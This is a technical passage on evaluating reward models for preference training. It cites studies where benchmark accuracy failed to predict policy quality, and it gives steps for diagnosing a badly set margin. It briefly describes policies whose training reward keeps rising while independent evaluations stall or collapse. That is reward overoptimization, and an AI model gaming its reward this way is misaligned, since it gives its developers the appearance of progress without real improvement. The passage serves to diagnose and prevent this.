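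*AIR* (He et al.) reports a clearer mismatch between an annotator's benchmark score and the performance of the resulting policy. It compared two annotators for DPO data, a Skywork reward model with a RewardBench score of 94.3 and a general Llama model with a score of 84.0 that wrote its ratings as text. The policies trained on the Llama model's ratings scored higher on every benchmark, by 1.4 points on average. The two models may also have produced pairs with different quality gaps, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy.

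*R-Align* (2026) describes a more serious failure in reinforcement learning. It compared two reward models that write their judgements as text, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had comparable accuracy on three benchmarks. It used each to train the same eight-billion-parameter policy under the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the policy also kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction-following, but with RRM-32B its average score on those tests collapsed.

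Such mismatches arise partly because a benchmark uses a fixed set of responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to the training prompts and the current policy's responses. If these differ greatly from the benchmark's, accuracy on the benchmark can be misleading. A developer can reduce the problem by collecting new comparisons of the policy's own responses at several stages of training and repeating the earlier checks on them.

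Like other faults in the reward, a badly set margin shows up in the policy's results as a reward that keeps rising while independent evaluations level off or fall. To find out whether the margin is responsible, the developer has to train a second policy on a reward model trained without a margin and compare the two policies at the same divergence from the reference model. If the policy trained with the margin is worse at the same β but not at the same divergence, the reward model's scores were probably too large, and rescaling them may be enough. If it is still worse at the same divergence, the margin has probably changed which responses the reward model prefers.
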